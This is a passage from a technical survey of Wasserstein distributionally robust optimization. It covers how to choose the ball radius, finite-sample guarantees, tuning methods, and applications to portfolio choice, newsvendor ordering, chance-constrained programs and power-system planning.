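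The average distance moved by the furthest-moving tenth of the mass is at least the overall average and at most ten times as large, so the new ball of radius ε lies inside the type-1 ball of radius ε and contains the type-1 ball of radius ε/10. The new ball still contains heavy-tailed distributions, and a vanishing mass can still travel any distance, but that mass can add only a tenth as much to the expected loss as it could in the type-1 ball of radius ε. The worst-case problem is no longer convex in the distribution in general, though Li and Mao show that it still reduces to convex programs for many losses.

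The complaint of Byeon (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Optimization…*, is almost the opposite, that the robust decision may not be cautious at all. Byeon studies two-stage problems with an uncertain right-hand side, such as demand, where ξ can be any vector or any nonnegative vector. The worst-case expectation is then the average loss plus εL, where L does not depend on the decision x. The radius changes the certificate, but the decision is the SAA decision at every finite radius. With one recorded demand D, unit cost c and selling price p, a type-1 newsvendor who allows any real demand always orders D, while a type-2 newsvendor orders

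max(0, D − (ε/2)√(p/(p − c))).

For D = 10, p = 5, c = 4.5 and ε = 1, the order is 8.42, and it falls further as the profit margin shrinks.

The robust decision is the same as the SAA decision because the steepest slope is the same for every x. Byeon attributes the match to the "pathological" distribution that sends a vanishing mass ever further, but that is only part of the explanation. When some data point already lies on the steepest piece, the worst case can instead move that point's whole mass by Nε, and the decision is still the SAA decision.

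Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn see the worst-case distributions as an advantage and recommend them for stress tests, which show a decision-maker which scenarios would hurt a candidate decision most. These scenarios can lie outside the data, unlike those from a Kullback-Leibler ball. The worst cases from older ambiguity sets were not obviously more realistic. Gao and Kleywegt point out that, for the newsvendor problem, Scarf's mean-and-variance set produces a worst-case distribution with only two points, and the resulting order does poorly under more likely scenarios.

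By Markov's inequality, the radius also limits how much probability can move far. At most a fraction ε/r can move a distance of r or more, so with ε = 0.5 at most 5% can move 10 crates or more. Bounding the support guarantees that a worst case exists. If ξ cannot exceed 10 in the counterexample, the worst case at ε = 0.5 puts probability 1/20 at 10 and leaves the rest at 0. Its expected loss is 0.45, compared with the unattainable 0.5 without the cap, so the cap lowers the bound by only a tenth here. A stress test on the capped problem also uses a scenario that the seller can take seriously.

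A bounded support only partly resolves Byeon's complaint. At small radii the optimal λ can be so large that the penalty for moving probability at least offsets any increase in loss, and the type-1 decision is again the SAA decision. At large radii the ball contains the distribution that puts all its probability on the worst point of the support, and the decision is the same as in classical robust optimisation. The radius at which this happens is never larger for the type-1 ball than for the type-2 ball. In the seller's example it is 6 for type-1 and 6.22 for type-2.

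Byeon concludes that the type-1 decision differs from both the SAA and robust decisions over a range of radii no wider than the type-2 range. On three facility-location problems with five data points each, the type-1 decision matched the SAA decision at small radii, then changed abruptly as the radius grew and soon matched the robust decision. The type-2 decision changed gradually, and its median cost on new data was no higher than the type-1 decision's at any radius tested.

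## How large the ball should be

At small radii the type-1 decision often coincides with the SAA decision, and at large radii it coincides with the fully robust one, so ε determines how cautious the firm is. One principled choice is the smallest radius at which the ball contains the true distribution P with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

### A ball that contains the true distribution

The distance between P and the empirical distribution is random, because the data are. In 2015 Fournier and Guillin bounded the probability that this distance is large, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn built their guarantee on the result. It assumes light tails, meaning that for some exponent a > 1 the expectation A = E_P[exp(‖ξ‖^a)] is finite. Every distribution on a bounded set meets this condition, and so does a normal distribution, with a = 1.5 for example. An exponential distribution does not, and neither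 do the heavy-tailed distributions that analysts often fit to financial returns. Under the assumption, for every N and every m other than 2,

probability that d_W(P, P̂_N) ≥ ε is at most c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^max(m,2)) if ε ≤ 1, and at most c₁ exp(−c₂ N ε^a) if ε > 1.

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on a, A and m. For m = 2 there is a similar but messier formula.

To find the radius, set the right side equal to a tolerated failure probability β and take logarithms. Once N is at least log(c₁/β)/c₂, this gives

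ε_N(β) = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m,2)).

With fewer data, the exponent is 1/a. In high dimensions, higher confidence requires only a slightly larger radius. Since c₁ is at least 1, cutting β from 10% to 1% at most doubles the logarithm, which for m = 10 raises the radius by at most about 7%.

The finite-sample guarantee then takes two lines. Let x̂ be the robust decision and Ĵ_N its certificate.

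1. With probability at least 1 − β, the ball of radius ε_N(β) contains P.
2. Whenever it does, E_P[ℓ(x̂, ξ)] ≤ sup over Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ(x̂, ξ)] = Ĵ_N.

The loss does not appear in the first line, so the same event covers every decision at once, including one the firm found by searching thousands of candidates on the same data. The optimizer's curse therefore does not invalidate this certificate. The probability 1 − β refers to repeated samples of size N, and a firm with one sample cannot tell whether its own ball contains P.

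The formula is hard to use in practice because its constants depend on A, which is an expectation under the unknown P. Kuhn and colleagues point to explicit constants that Fournier published in 2023, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that constants computed from the original proof give a ball much larger than necessary, one that fails to contain P far less often than β allows.

### Consistency

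For a fixed β, the radius falls to zero as N grows. To make the certificate converge to the true optimal value J⋆, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also let β shrink with N, fast enough that the sum of the β_N is finite but slowly enough that the radius still falls to zero. By the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the finite sum implies that, with probability 1, P lies outside the ball for only finitely many N, so the certificate is at least J⋆ from some sample size on. They suggest β_N = exp(−√N), which makes the radius fall like N^(−1/(2 max(m,2))), with half the exponent of the fixed-β radius.

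The certificate must also converge to J⋆. Suppose that x⋆ is an optimal decision under P and its loss has Lipschitz constant L. If the ball contains P, every distribution in it is within 2ε_N of P by the triangle inequality, so the worst-case expected loss of x⋆, and hence the certificate, is at most J⋆ + 2Lε_N. If the loss is not Lipschitz, the proof approximates it from above by a decreasing sequence of Lipschitz functions and applies the bound to each.

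Such a sequence exists only if the loss is upper semicontinuous and grows at most linearly. No such sequence exists in the two earlier examples where the certificate fails to converge. In one, the loss is ξ², and no Lipschitz function lies above it on the whole line. In the other, the loss is 0 at 0 and jumps to 1 immediately to the right, so any continuous function above it is at least 1 at 0.

The decisions converge too, in that any limit of a subsequence of robust decisions is optimal under P. This requires the feasible set to be closed and the loss to be lower semicontinuous in x, so that it takes the lower value at a jump. Without lower semicontinuity, the result can fail. Suppose the loss does not depend on ξ and is 0 for x below ½ and 1 for x from ½ to 1. Then x = (N − 1)/(2N) is optimal for every N, but these decisions approach ½, where the loss is 1.

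Kuhn and colleagues also describe a later proof by Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, which derives convergence from the duality theorem without a concentration bound. This proof does not show that the certificate approaches J⋆ from above. SAA is also consistent under its own conditions, so consistency is not a reason to prefer the robust method.

### The dimension problem

For m > 2, the radius needed for the ball to contain P shrinks like N^(−1/m). With ten uncertain quantities (m = 10), halving the radius takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. If the radius shrank like N^(−1/2), halving it would take only four times as much.

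A better proof would not help, because the slow rate comes from geometry. Let P be uniform on the unit cube in m dimensions and measure distance in the ∞-norm. The points within r of a given data point fill a volume of at most (2r)^m, so the points within r of any of the N data points fill at most N(2r)^m. Choose r to make this ½. Then at least half of the probability has to move a distance of r or more, and the Wasserstein distance between P and P̂_N is at least

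r/2 = ¼ (2N)^(−1/m).

For m = 10 and N = 1,000 this is 0.117, whatever the sample. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) cites a result from quantisation theory that even the closest distribution on N points cannot approach P faster than N^(−1/m), so choosing the points carefully would not change the rate.

Suppose the loss is the average of the ten coordinates. Its Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm is 1, so if the firm does not restrict the support, a ball of radius ε adds ε to the average loss on the data. A ball that contains P therefore adds at least 0.117. The average of this loss over 1,000 data points has a standard error of 0.0029, so a margin of 0.005 would give 95% confidence, and the ball adds about 25 times as much as the firm needs.

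### When the ball misses the true distribution

The margin is large because the guarantee covers every possible loss, but the firm cares about only one family of losses. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the certificate can be valid even when P is outside the ball. In the example, a ball of radius 0.005 is far too small to contain P. But it contains the data shifted up by 0.005 in every coordinate, and with 95% probability the expected loss under this shifted distribution is at least as high as under P, which is enough for the certificate to hold.

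A similar argument covers all linear losses ⟨x, ξ⟩ together. The steepness of such a loss is ‖x‖₁, and its true mean exceeds its sample mean by at most ‖x‖₁ times the largest error in the sample mean of any coordinate, so a radius equal to that largest error is enough for every x. In the cube example, this radius is about 0.026 at 95% confidence. The largest of m such errors grows like √(log m / N), so going from 10 to 1,000 coordinates multiplies the radius by roughly 1.7.

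Kuhn and colleagues state in their 2019 tutorial that a radius of the same order, √(log m / N), gives similar finite-sample guarantees for type-1 balls more generally, provided that P has a density and the family of losses is smoothly parameterised.

### Profile inference

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy were the first to justify radii of order N^(−1/2) for a broad class of problems. As Gao (2020) explains in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, they look for the smallest radius at which, with high probability, the ball contains at least one distribution under which a truly optimal decision x⋆ is also optimal. That distribution need not be the true distribution P.

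Estimating a mean shows how the rule works. Suppose a firm wants the x that minimises the expected value of (x − ξ)², where ξ is a single number. The best x under any distribution Q is the mean of Q, so x⋆ is the true mean, and the ball must contain some distribution with that mean. A distribution whose mean differs from that of the data by δ > 0 is at least δ away in both the type-1 and the type-2 distance, and shifting every data point by δ attains this minimum. The distance from the data to the nearest distribution with the true mean, which Blanchet and his co-authors call the Wasserstein profile function, is therefore the absolute error of the sample mean. By the central limit theorem, this error is below 1.96σ/√N with probability of about 95%, where σ is the standard deviation of ξ. With σ = 10 crates and N = 100, the radius is 1.96 crates. The decisions that are optimal under some distribution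 in the ball then form the textbook confidence interval for the mean.

In higher dimensions, the condition that x⋆ be optimal is usually a few equations, for instance that the average gradient of the loss in x is zero. The data need to move only far enough to satisfy these equations, which takes much less transport than reproducing all of P.

The result concerns the optimal decision and does not directly bound its expected loss under P, because another distribution with the same optimal decision can give it a lower expected loss. The result is also asymptotic, with the dimension fixed as N goes to infinity. Gao objects that robust methods are most useful when the sample is small relative to the dimension.

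### Finite-sample bounds at the faster rate

Gao closes this gap with a bound that holds at every sample size. Informally, for Wasserstein distances of any type between 1 and 2, a radius of order 1/√N (up to logarithmic factors) ensures with high probability that

E_P[ℓ(x, ξ)] ≤ worst-case expectation of x + a residual of order 1/N, for every x in the family at once.

A simplified version for type 1 starts with a single decision. The argument assumes a transport inequality, which is a condition on P. For some constant τ and every distribution Q, it requires

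d_W(Q, P) ≤ √(2τ · relative entropy of Q from P).

This holds when the tails of P are at least as light as those of a normal distribution. It implies that a loss with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

probability that E_P[ℓ] > average loss on the data + Lε is at most exp(−Nε²/(2τ)).

Setting the right side equal to β and solving for ε gives ε = √(2τ log(1/β)/N). The radius depends on the dimension m only through τ, and Gao finds this dependence mild in many applications.

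The union bound extends the guarantee to K candidate decisions by replacing β with β/K. At β = 5%, the radius for a million candidates is only 2.4 times the radius for one, because K appears inside a logarithm under a square root. For a continuum of decisions, one can place a fine grid over the feasible set and bound the change in the loss between grid points. Gao uses sharper versions of this idea, including one based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of functions can fit random noise.

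The last step is to replace "average loss plus Lε" with the worst-case expectation. According to Gao's lemma, the two are equal if the support is unbounded and the loss reaches its steepest slope far from the data. On a bounded support, the worst-case expectation can exceed the average loss by less than Lε, as it does for the seller at larger radii, so this argument is no longer sufficient.

If the firm uses a ball that need not contain P, it gives up some generality. The radius then depends on how rich the firm's family of losses is and on stronger assumptions about the tails, and the certificate needs a small correction. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) relaxes one of these conditions by deriving finite-sample results for the standard Wasserstein method without transport inequalities.

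### Why N^(−1/2) is the critical rate

For a fixed decision whose loss is convex with Lipschitz constant L on an unrestricted support, the certificate is the average loss on the data plus Lε. The average fluctuates around the true expected loss by about σ/√N, where σ is here the standard deviation of the loss. If ε = c/√N, the probability that the certificate is valid tends to the chance that a standard normal variable is below cL/σ, which is 90% when cL = 1.28σ. If ε shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), this probability tends to 50% and the firm might as well use SAA. If ε shrinks more slowly, the probability tends to 100%, but the margin Lε becomes much larger than the sampling error.

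According to the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, Blanchet and Shapiro proved in 2023 that the same three regimes occur for robust optimisation problems in general, under regularity conditions. For m > 2, the radius N^(−1/m) falls in the slow regime. Ignoring constants, this radius is about 0.4 at N = 10,000 and m = 10, whereas N^(−1/2) is 0.01.

The survey also covers an intermediate case, in which the loss depends on ξ only through k weighted sums of its coordinates, with k less than the full dimension. In linear prediction k is 1, so a one-dimensional concentration bound is enough and the radius can shrink like N^(−1/2). For k greater than 2, Nietert and colleagues obtained the rate N^(−1/k).

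Other results in the survey bound the regret, the amount by which the robust decision's true expected loss exceeds J⋆. A simple version follows from the consistency argument above. If the ball contains P, the regret is at most 2ε times the Lipschitz constant of the loss at x⋆. The bound does not depend on how steep the loss is at other decisions, so if some nearly optimal decision is insensitive to ξ, the robust method will do almost as well. In my view this would be the best theoretical argument for the method over SAA if it did not use the large radius needed for the ball to contain P.

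These rates assume that the data are independent draws from P. If the data come from a related but different distribution, collecting more does not remove the difference, and the radius should not shrink to zero. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) set the radius according to what is wrong with the data, using, for example, a bound on the measurement noise or the size of the shift between the two populations. When a firm has several imperfect sources, they build one ambiguity set per source and guard only against distributions that belong to every set, which is less conservative than merging the sources into a single ball.

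### Setting the radius from data

Firms rarely use these formulas because the constants are unknown. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend tuning the radius on the data and describe three ways to do it. They search over 28 candidate radii: 0, 0.001 to 0.009, 0.01 to 0.09 and 0.1 to 0.9.

Two methods choose the radius using held-back data. With the holdout method, the firm splits the data once, say 80/20, solves the problem on the 80% for several radii, and keeps the decision that does best on the 20%. With k-fold cross-validation, it averages the best radii from k such splits and solves again on all the data with that average.

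The firm can use the bootstrap to choose a radius that makes the certificate reliable, rather than one that gives a decision with low loss. It draws 50 samples of size N from its own data, with replacement. Each resample omits about 37% of the original points, which serve as its validation set. For each radius, the firm solves the problem on every resample and compares the certificate with the decision's average loss on the omitted points. To target 90% reliability, it picks the smallest radius at which the certificate exceeds that loss in at least 45 of the 50 resamples, then solves the problem on the original data with that radius.

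| Method | Goal | Robust problems to solve | Data behind the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, 80/20 | Low cost on new data | 28 | 80% |
| 5-fold cross-validation | Low cost on new data | 141 | All |
| Bootstrap, 50 resamples | Reliable certificate | 1,401 | All |

The search along a line between the SAA and robust decisions, described earlier, avoids most of these solves. A newsvendor with unrestricted demand makes the SAA decision at every radius, so tuning the radius cannot lower the cost.

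Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn found that radii tuned for low cost can give unreliable certificates. In their simulated portfolio problem, all the tuned radii shrank at about N^(−1/2). The certificates from the bootstrap held noticeably more often than the targets of 75% and 90%, which they suspect is because the resamples overlap. No theorem guarantees that the bootstrap will be conservative in other problems.

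The two-line proof fails for a tuned radius, because its first line requires a radius fixed before the firm sees the data. This matters, for example, when demand is occasionally very high but the sample happens to contain no such days. The held-out points come from the same sample, so they contain none either, and validation favours a small radius even though the firm needs a large one. Choosing the best of 28 candidates also brings back a little of the optimizer's curse.

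A firm can keep the guarantee by never going below a radius that the theory justifies in advance, but then tuning can only make it more cautious. Alternatively, it can set aside test data that it doesn't use to choose the decision or the radius. The average loss on n test points plus 1.64 standard errors is then an approximate 95% upper bound on the decision's expected cost, regardless of the dimension or how the firm chose the decision. With 20 test points the margin is 0.37 standard deviations of the loss, and the normal approximation is rough if large losses are rare. The firm also can't use those 20 points to choose the decision, which is a substantial drawback when N is 100.

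## Use in finance and operations

For a fixed radius ε, the effect of a Wasserstein ball on a decision depends on the loss function. If the loss is convex in ξ with Lipschitz constant L(x), and ξ can take any value, the worst-case expected loss is the average loss on the data plus εL(x). In portfolio choice, L(x) varies with the decision x, so the ball changes the portfolio. When a shop orders stock, L(x) is the same for every order, so the ball changes the certificate (the upper bound on expected loss) but not the order.

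### The robust portfolio problem

An investor divides capital among m assets whose yearly returns are ξ. The weights x are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the portfolio loses −⟨x, ξ⟩. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn minimise the expected loss plus ρ times the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average of the worst α share of losses. The number ρ ≥ 0 expresses risk aversion. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev turns CVaR into a minimisation:

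CVaR_α(loss) = min over τ of { τ + (1/α) E[max(loss − τ, 0)] }.

The best τ is the loss level that separates the worst α share from the rest. With τ as an extra decision variable, the investor minimises the expectation of the larger of two affine functions of ξ:

−⟨x, ξ⟩ + ρτ and −(1 + ρ/α)⟨x, ξ⟩ + ρ(1 − 1/α)τ.

The second function is the steeper one, with steepness (1 + ρ/α)‖x‖∗ for every τ. If returns can take any value, the worst case over the ball is therefore

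average loss on the data + ρ · CVaR_α on the data + ε(1 + ρ/α)‖x‖∗.

This derivation fixes τ before the opponent picks a distribution, which does not overstate the harm he can do here, though in principle it could. He can move the worst α share of the probability a distance ε/α in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which uses the whole budget ε. The average loss then rises by ε‖x‖∗ and the CVaR by ε‖x‖∗/α, as in the formula.

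### Why a large radius leads to equal weights

As ε grows, the penalty outweighs the data and the investor picks the portfolio with the smallest ‖x‖∗. If the 1-norm measures distance, ‖x‖∗ is the largest weight, because the opponent does most harm by attacking the biggest holding. When m weights add up to 1, the largest is smallest, at 1/m, only if all the weights are equal. The portfolio also tends to equal weights under every other p-norm with finite p. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal first showed in 2012 that equal weights are optimal under high ambiguity, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive the result from their convex program. Under the 1-norm the investor reaches equal weights at a finite radius, since the largest weight rises at a positive rate in every direction away from equal weights.

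With the ∞-norm, however, the penalty is the same for every portfolio without short sales, because the dual norm is the 1-norm, which equals 1 for all of them. The investor therefore holds the SAA portfolio at every radius.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also state the equal-weights limit for returns that cannot fall below −100%, but it fails in that case. When the radius is large enough, the worst-case distribution sets every return to −100% in every scenario, so every portfolio loses everything and all portfolios tie. At smaller radii, the closed form and the pull towards equal weights still hold as long as the worst scenarios can be shifted by ε/α without any return falling below −100%.

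### The 2018 experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested the method on a simulated market with 10 assets. Each return is the sum of a normal shock common to all assets and an independent normal term. The mean and spread of the independent term both grow with the asset's index i. The mean is 3i%, so average returns run from 3% to 30%. They set α = 20% and ρ = 10 and measured distance in the 1-norm, which makes the robust problem a linear program. The penalty is then 51ε times the largest weight. At ε = 0.01 it is 0.51 for a single-asset portfolio and 0.051 for equal weights.

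The first test used a range of radii and samples of 30, 300 and 3,000 returns, with 200 simulated samples of each size. The weights drifted towards 10% each as the radius grew. Performance on new data improved up to a critical radius and then worsened, consistently across the simulations. Since a very large radius gives equal weights, a moderate radius did better than equal weights in this market, where the assets differ. The certificate's reliability, the share of samples in which it exceeded the portfolio's true cost, rose sharply towards 100% near the critical radius. The paper reports this pattern in every simulation but does not prove it.

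The second test used different sample sizes to compare the Wasserstein portfolios with those from SAA and from a robust method by Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, which guards against every distribution that passes a goodness-of-fit test on the data. Both robust methods used held-out data to set the size of their ambiguity sets. The Wasserstein portfolios tended to do better on new data than the other two. Replacing a single holdout split with five-fold cross-validation improved both robust methods slightly and made their certificates much more reliable. The SAA certificates were too optimistic, especially in small samples.

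SAA did better when the aim was a certificate with a chosen reliability. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn added a constant, chosen by the bootstrap, to the SAA value. The resulting certificates came close to their target reliabilities, whereas the Wasserstein certificates exceeded theirs. An investor who needs only a valid bound can get one from SAA plus a margin, so the ball's advantage in this experiment is that it gave better portfolios.

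The best possible radius at each sample size, computed from the true distribution, also shrank at about N^(−1/2), like the tuned radii. This is a roughly tenfold decrease between 30 and 3,000 observations. With yearly returns, 3,000 observations would require 3,000 years of a stable market, so N = 30 is the realistic case.

### A backtest on real stocks

*Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) included equal weights as a separate benchmark, which the 2018 experiment did not, and equal weights performed best on real data. The paper starts from the closed form without the mean term, in which the worst-case CVaR is the CVaR on the data plus (ε/α)‖x‖∗. The worst-case mean loss is the average loss plus ε‖x‖∗, so at α = 5% the same radius adds 20 times as much to the CVaR as to the mean loss.

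The backtest used monthly returns of 25 Dow Jones stocks from January 1996 to December 2024. Each month, the portfolios were re-estimated from the previous 60 months of returns and rebalanced. The radius was chosen using either the last 24 months of that window or a Bayesian measure of uncertainty in the estimated return distribution. The table gives the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return divided by its volatility, before and after trading costs of 0.2% of the amount traded. Turnover is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights.

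| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio | After costs | Average loss in the worst 5% of months | Monthly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.760 | 0.756 | 9.9% | 4% |
| Mean-variance | 0.639 | 0.540 | 13.1% | 76% |
| Mean-variance, shrunk covariances | 0.745 | 0.702 | 10.6% | 30% |
| Type-1 ball, tuned radius | 0.652 | 0.552 | 12.6% | 77% |
| Type-1 ball on CVaR, tuned radius | 0.687 | 0.551 | 10.8% | 86% |
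| Wasserstein ball, Bayesian radius | 0.672 | 0.617 | 11.3% | 38% |

The robust portfolios did slightly better than plain mean-variance optimisation and worse than equal weights. The differences are small relative to the noise. The gap of 0.108 between equal weights and the tuned type-1 portfolio has a 95% interval from −0.038 to 0.245. The 25 stocks are present-day index members with complete price histories, which inflates the results of every method.

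The robust portfolio approaches equal weights as the radius grows, so a better choice of radius could have closed most of the gap. The high turnover suggests that tuning often picked small or unstable radii. The worst 5% of 24 months is just over one month, so tuning the radius on tail losses uses almost no data. In simulated markets with 10 to 50 assets, radii tuned on 24 months gave a CVaR 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points worse than the best radius, while the Bayesian radius came within 0.07 points.

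Another of Noguer i Alonso's simulations overstates the benefit of robustness. As he raised the radius from 0 to 0.05, the CVaR on new data fell from 3.21% to 2.47%, without the worsening seen in 2018. But his ten assets were independent and had the same mean and volatility, so the truly optimal portfolio had equal weights, and a larger radius could only help by pulling the portfolio towards them.

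### Why the newsvendor's order does not move

In the earlier examples, the seller had already stocked 5 crates. Here the seller chooses the order x, still paying 3 for each crate of unmet demand and 1 for each unsold crate, and the recorded demands are 2, 4 and 6. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) restates the result that the SAA order is the ⌈qN⌉-th smallest recorded demand, where q is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs. Here q = ¾, so the SAA order is the third smallest demand, 6 crates, with an average loss of 2.

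For every order x, the loss rises by 3 per crate when demand moves up from x and by 1 per crate when it moves down, so its Lipschitz constant is always 3. On the whole real line, the worst-case expectation is therefore the average loss plus 3ε for every x, and the best order is 6 at every radius. Only the certificate changes, from 2 to 2 + 3ε. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn credit the observation to Vishal Gupta and suggest that it could explain why SAA often does surprisingly well on such problems. That goes a little far, because the guarantee for the SAA order loosens as ε grows and is compatible with poor performance.

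Fixing the mean of demand would not help. Any upward shift in demand then needs an equal downward shift, so half of the transport budget ε raises the loss at a rate of 3 and the other half at a rate of 1, and the worst case is the average loss plus 2ε for every order quantity. A limit on the variance has more effect, because it prevents the worst-case distribution from moving a tiny probability very far. *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor with Moment Constraints* (Singh and Zhang, 2020) studies Wasserstein balls with moment constraints more generally and applies them to car sales.

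A bounded support can move the order, and it does so abruptly. Let demand lie between 0 and 10. At an order of 6, the opponent still gains 3 per crate by moving the demand of 6 up to 10. At an order of 6 + δ, with δ up to 2, he gains only 3 − δ, but the average loss on the data is higher by δ. For radii up to 4/3 the worst-case expectation is therefore

2 + 3ε + δ(1 − ε).

For ε below 1, the best order is 6, the SAA order. Just above ε = 1 it jumps to 8, where changing an observed demand raises the loss by at most 1 per crate of change. It stays at 8 until ε = 3.5, then drops to 7.5, the order that minimises the largest possible loss.

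For goods with a thin margin, a lower limit on demand is enough to make the optimal order jump as the radius ε grows. Byeon's newsvendor from earlier pays 4.5 per newspaper, sells at 5 and has seen a single demand of 10. The insensitivity result needs demand that can be negative, which Byeon interprets as customers selling newspapers back at the full price. If demand cannot fall below 0, the worst-case loss of an order x up to 10 is x(ε − 1)/2 for radii up to 10. The newsvendor therefore orders 10 newspapers when ε is below 1 and none when it is above 1.

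Type-2 balls give smoother answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) gives an example with 1,000 simulated demands and a type-2 radius of 10, where the robust order is 111.54 and the SAA order is 116.60. Byeon simulated the thin-margin newsvendor 2,500 times at each radius, with normal demand of mean 10. At one radius the average type-2 order almost equalled the optimal order, but that radius would be hard to find from a single observation.

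### Chance constraints

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also used their linear programs for fixed events to bound the probability that the tuned portfolio beats all three of the riskiest assets in the 2018 market. They found that the tuned radii shrank faster with N than in the portfolio problem, and conjecture that this is because there is no decision to overfit, so the ball has to cover only noise.

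In many problems, the set of safe outcomes depends on the decision x. A chance constraint requires ξ to lie in a safe set S(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, and the robust version requires this under every distribution in the ball. The firm then minimises a linear cost ⟨c, x⟩ over the decisions that satisfy the robust constraint.

Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, reduce the requirement to a condition on distances. The opponent breaks the constraint if the greedy rule described earlier, which moves the data points closest to failure first, gets more than a share δ of the probability out of the safe set. For ε > 0, a decision x is therefore acceptable exactly when

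(1/N) · (sum of the δN smallest distances from the data points to failure) ≥ ε.

If δN is not a whole number, the last point counts in part.

Suppose a depot has 20 recorded demands, the three largest being 30, 22 and 21 crates, and wants its stock to exceed demand with probability at least 90%. Here δN = 2, so the two smallest distances from a recorded demand to failure must add up to at least 20ε. With ε = 0.2 this sum must be at least 4, so the depot needs 26 crates: the demand of 30 already exceeds the stock and has distance 0, and the demand of 22 has distance 4. Without the ball, any stock above 21 would be enough.

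The difficulty is that a data point inside the failure region has distance 0 however deep inside it lies. For a single linear condition ⟨a(x), ξ⟩ < b(x), with a and b affine in x, the distance is the positive part of b(x) − ⟨a(x), ξ̂_i⟩, divided by ‖a(x)‖∗. The positive part makes the problem non-convex. Chen and colleagues handle it with a binary variable q_i for each data point, which is 1 if the firm gives the point up as a failure. With a large constant M, the program is

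minimise ⟨c, x⟩ over x, t, s_i ≥ 0 and q_i in {0, 1}, subject to

δN t − Σ s_i ≥ εN‖a(x)‖∗,

b(x) − ⟨a(x), ξ̂_i⟩ + M q_i ≥ t − s_i and M(1 − q_i) ≥ t − s_i for every i.

The variables t and s_i express the sum of the smallest distances without listing every combination of data points. Under the 1-norm or the ∞-norm, the resulting problem is a mixed-integer linear program. The ordinary chance constraint on the data also needs N binary variables and is NP-hard in general, so robustness adds only N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints. The approach extends to several conditions at once, provided that ξ does not multiply x.

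Firms often replace the chance constraint with a convex one, which requires the CVaR of the violation at level δ to be at most zero. Chen and colleagues show that this amounts to using signed distances, so that a point inside the failure region has a negative distance. For the depot at ε = 0.2, the distances x − 30 and x − 22 must then add up to 4, which takes 28 crates instead of the 26 needed under the exact constraint. At ε = 0.5 both methods give 31. The two agree if the optimal decision keeps every data point safe, and also if δ is at most 1/N. A firm with 100 observations and a tolerance of 1% can therefore solve the convex problem and still get an exact solution. In other cases the CVaR solution can be far worse than the exact one. The same is true of the Bonferroni approach, which splits the tolerance δ among several conditions. Neither approximation is always better than the other.

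Xie (2018), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, independently reached similar reformulations. The constant M tends to slow solvers. When all decisions are yes-or-no choices, Xie removes it and solves the problem by branch and cut, which splits the problem into cases and adds constraints that rule out fractional solutions.

Later work made these programs much faster to solve. The ball contains the empirical distribution, so every acceptable decision also satisfies the ordinary chance constraint, and any constraint known to be valid for that problem is valid here too. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs with Right-Hand Side Uncertainty under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) uses this link and a formulation with far fewer constraints to solve problems with thousands of data points in seconds, whereas earlier formulations handled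 hundreds. For the harder problems in which ξ multiplies x, *Strong Formulations for Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs with Left-Hand Side Uncertainty* (2020) reports much better solutions.

Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, extend these reformulations from type 1 to every type p. They compare the worst-case quantile of a loss over the ball with the worst-case quantile over a one-dimensional ball around the losses on the data. The two are equal exactly when the loss can rise at its maximum rate in some direction from every point and over any distance. The only convex losses that meet this condition are maxima of affine functions with equal steepness. When ξ does not multiply x, the steepness of each linear safety condition is a known number, so a firm can rescale several such conditions to the same steepness.

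### Energy and other two-stage decisions

A power system operator decides a day ahead which plants to switch on and adjusts their output once wind and demand are known. In a 2014 thesis, Zhao applied a Wasserstein ball to this unit commitment problem by solving a linear program with infinitely many constraints step by step. The finite convex programs did not yet exist.

When demand is uncertain, the operator can face the same insensitivity as the newsvendor, which Byeon found in two-stage problems generally. If the operator can always cut off customers at a fixed cost per megawatt-hour, the steepest slope would typically be that cost, whichever plants are running. If demand also has no upper limit, the robust operator switches on the same plants as the SAA operator but reports a higher expected cost. A type-1 ball changes the commitment only if the operator limits how far demand can stray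 from the forecast.

Uncertain fuel prices do change the decision. Under the 1-norm and with no limits on prices, the linear program for uncertain costs adds a penalty of ε times the largest quantity of any one fuel burned in the operator's plans. This penalty pushes the operator towards a balanced fuel mix, for the same reason that the investor moves towards equal weights.

In Byeon's facility-location problems, a firm chooses which facilities to open before it knows what customers will order. Byeon compared type-1 and type-2 balls run by run, with 20 runs per radius, and estimated the true cost from 2,000 further demand samples. Over a wide range of radii, the type-2 decisions cost no more than the type-1 decisions, within a tolerance of 0.1%, in all 20 runs. Byeon measured type-1 distances in the 1-norm and type-2 distances in the Euclidean norm, so part of the difference may come from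 the norm.

Type-1 balls did better in the clinic-scheduling experiment described earlier, where the Lipschitz constant of the cost varied with the schedule. The ball could therefore change the decision, and the robust schedules outperformed SAA.

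## Use in machine learning and control

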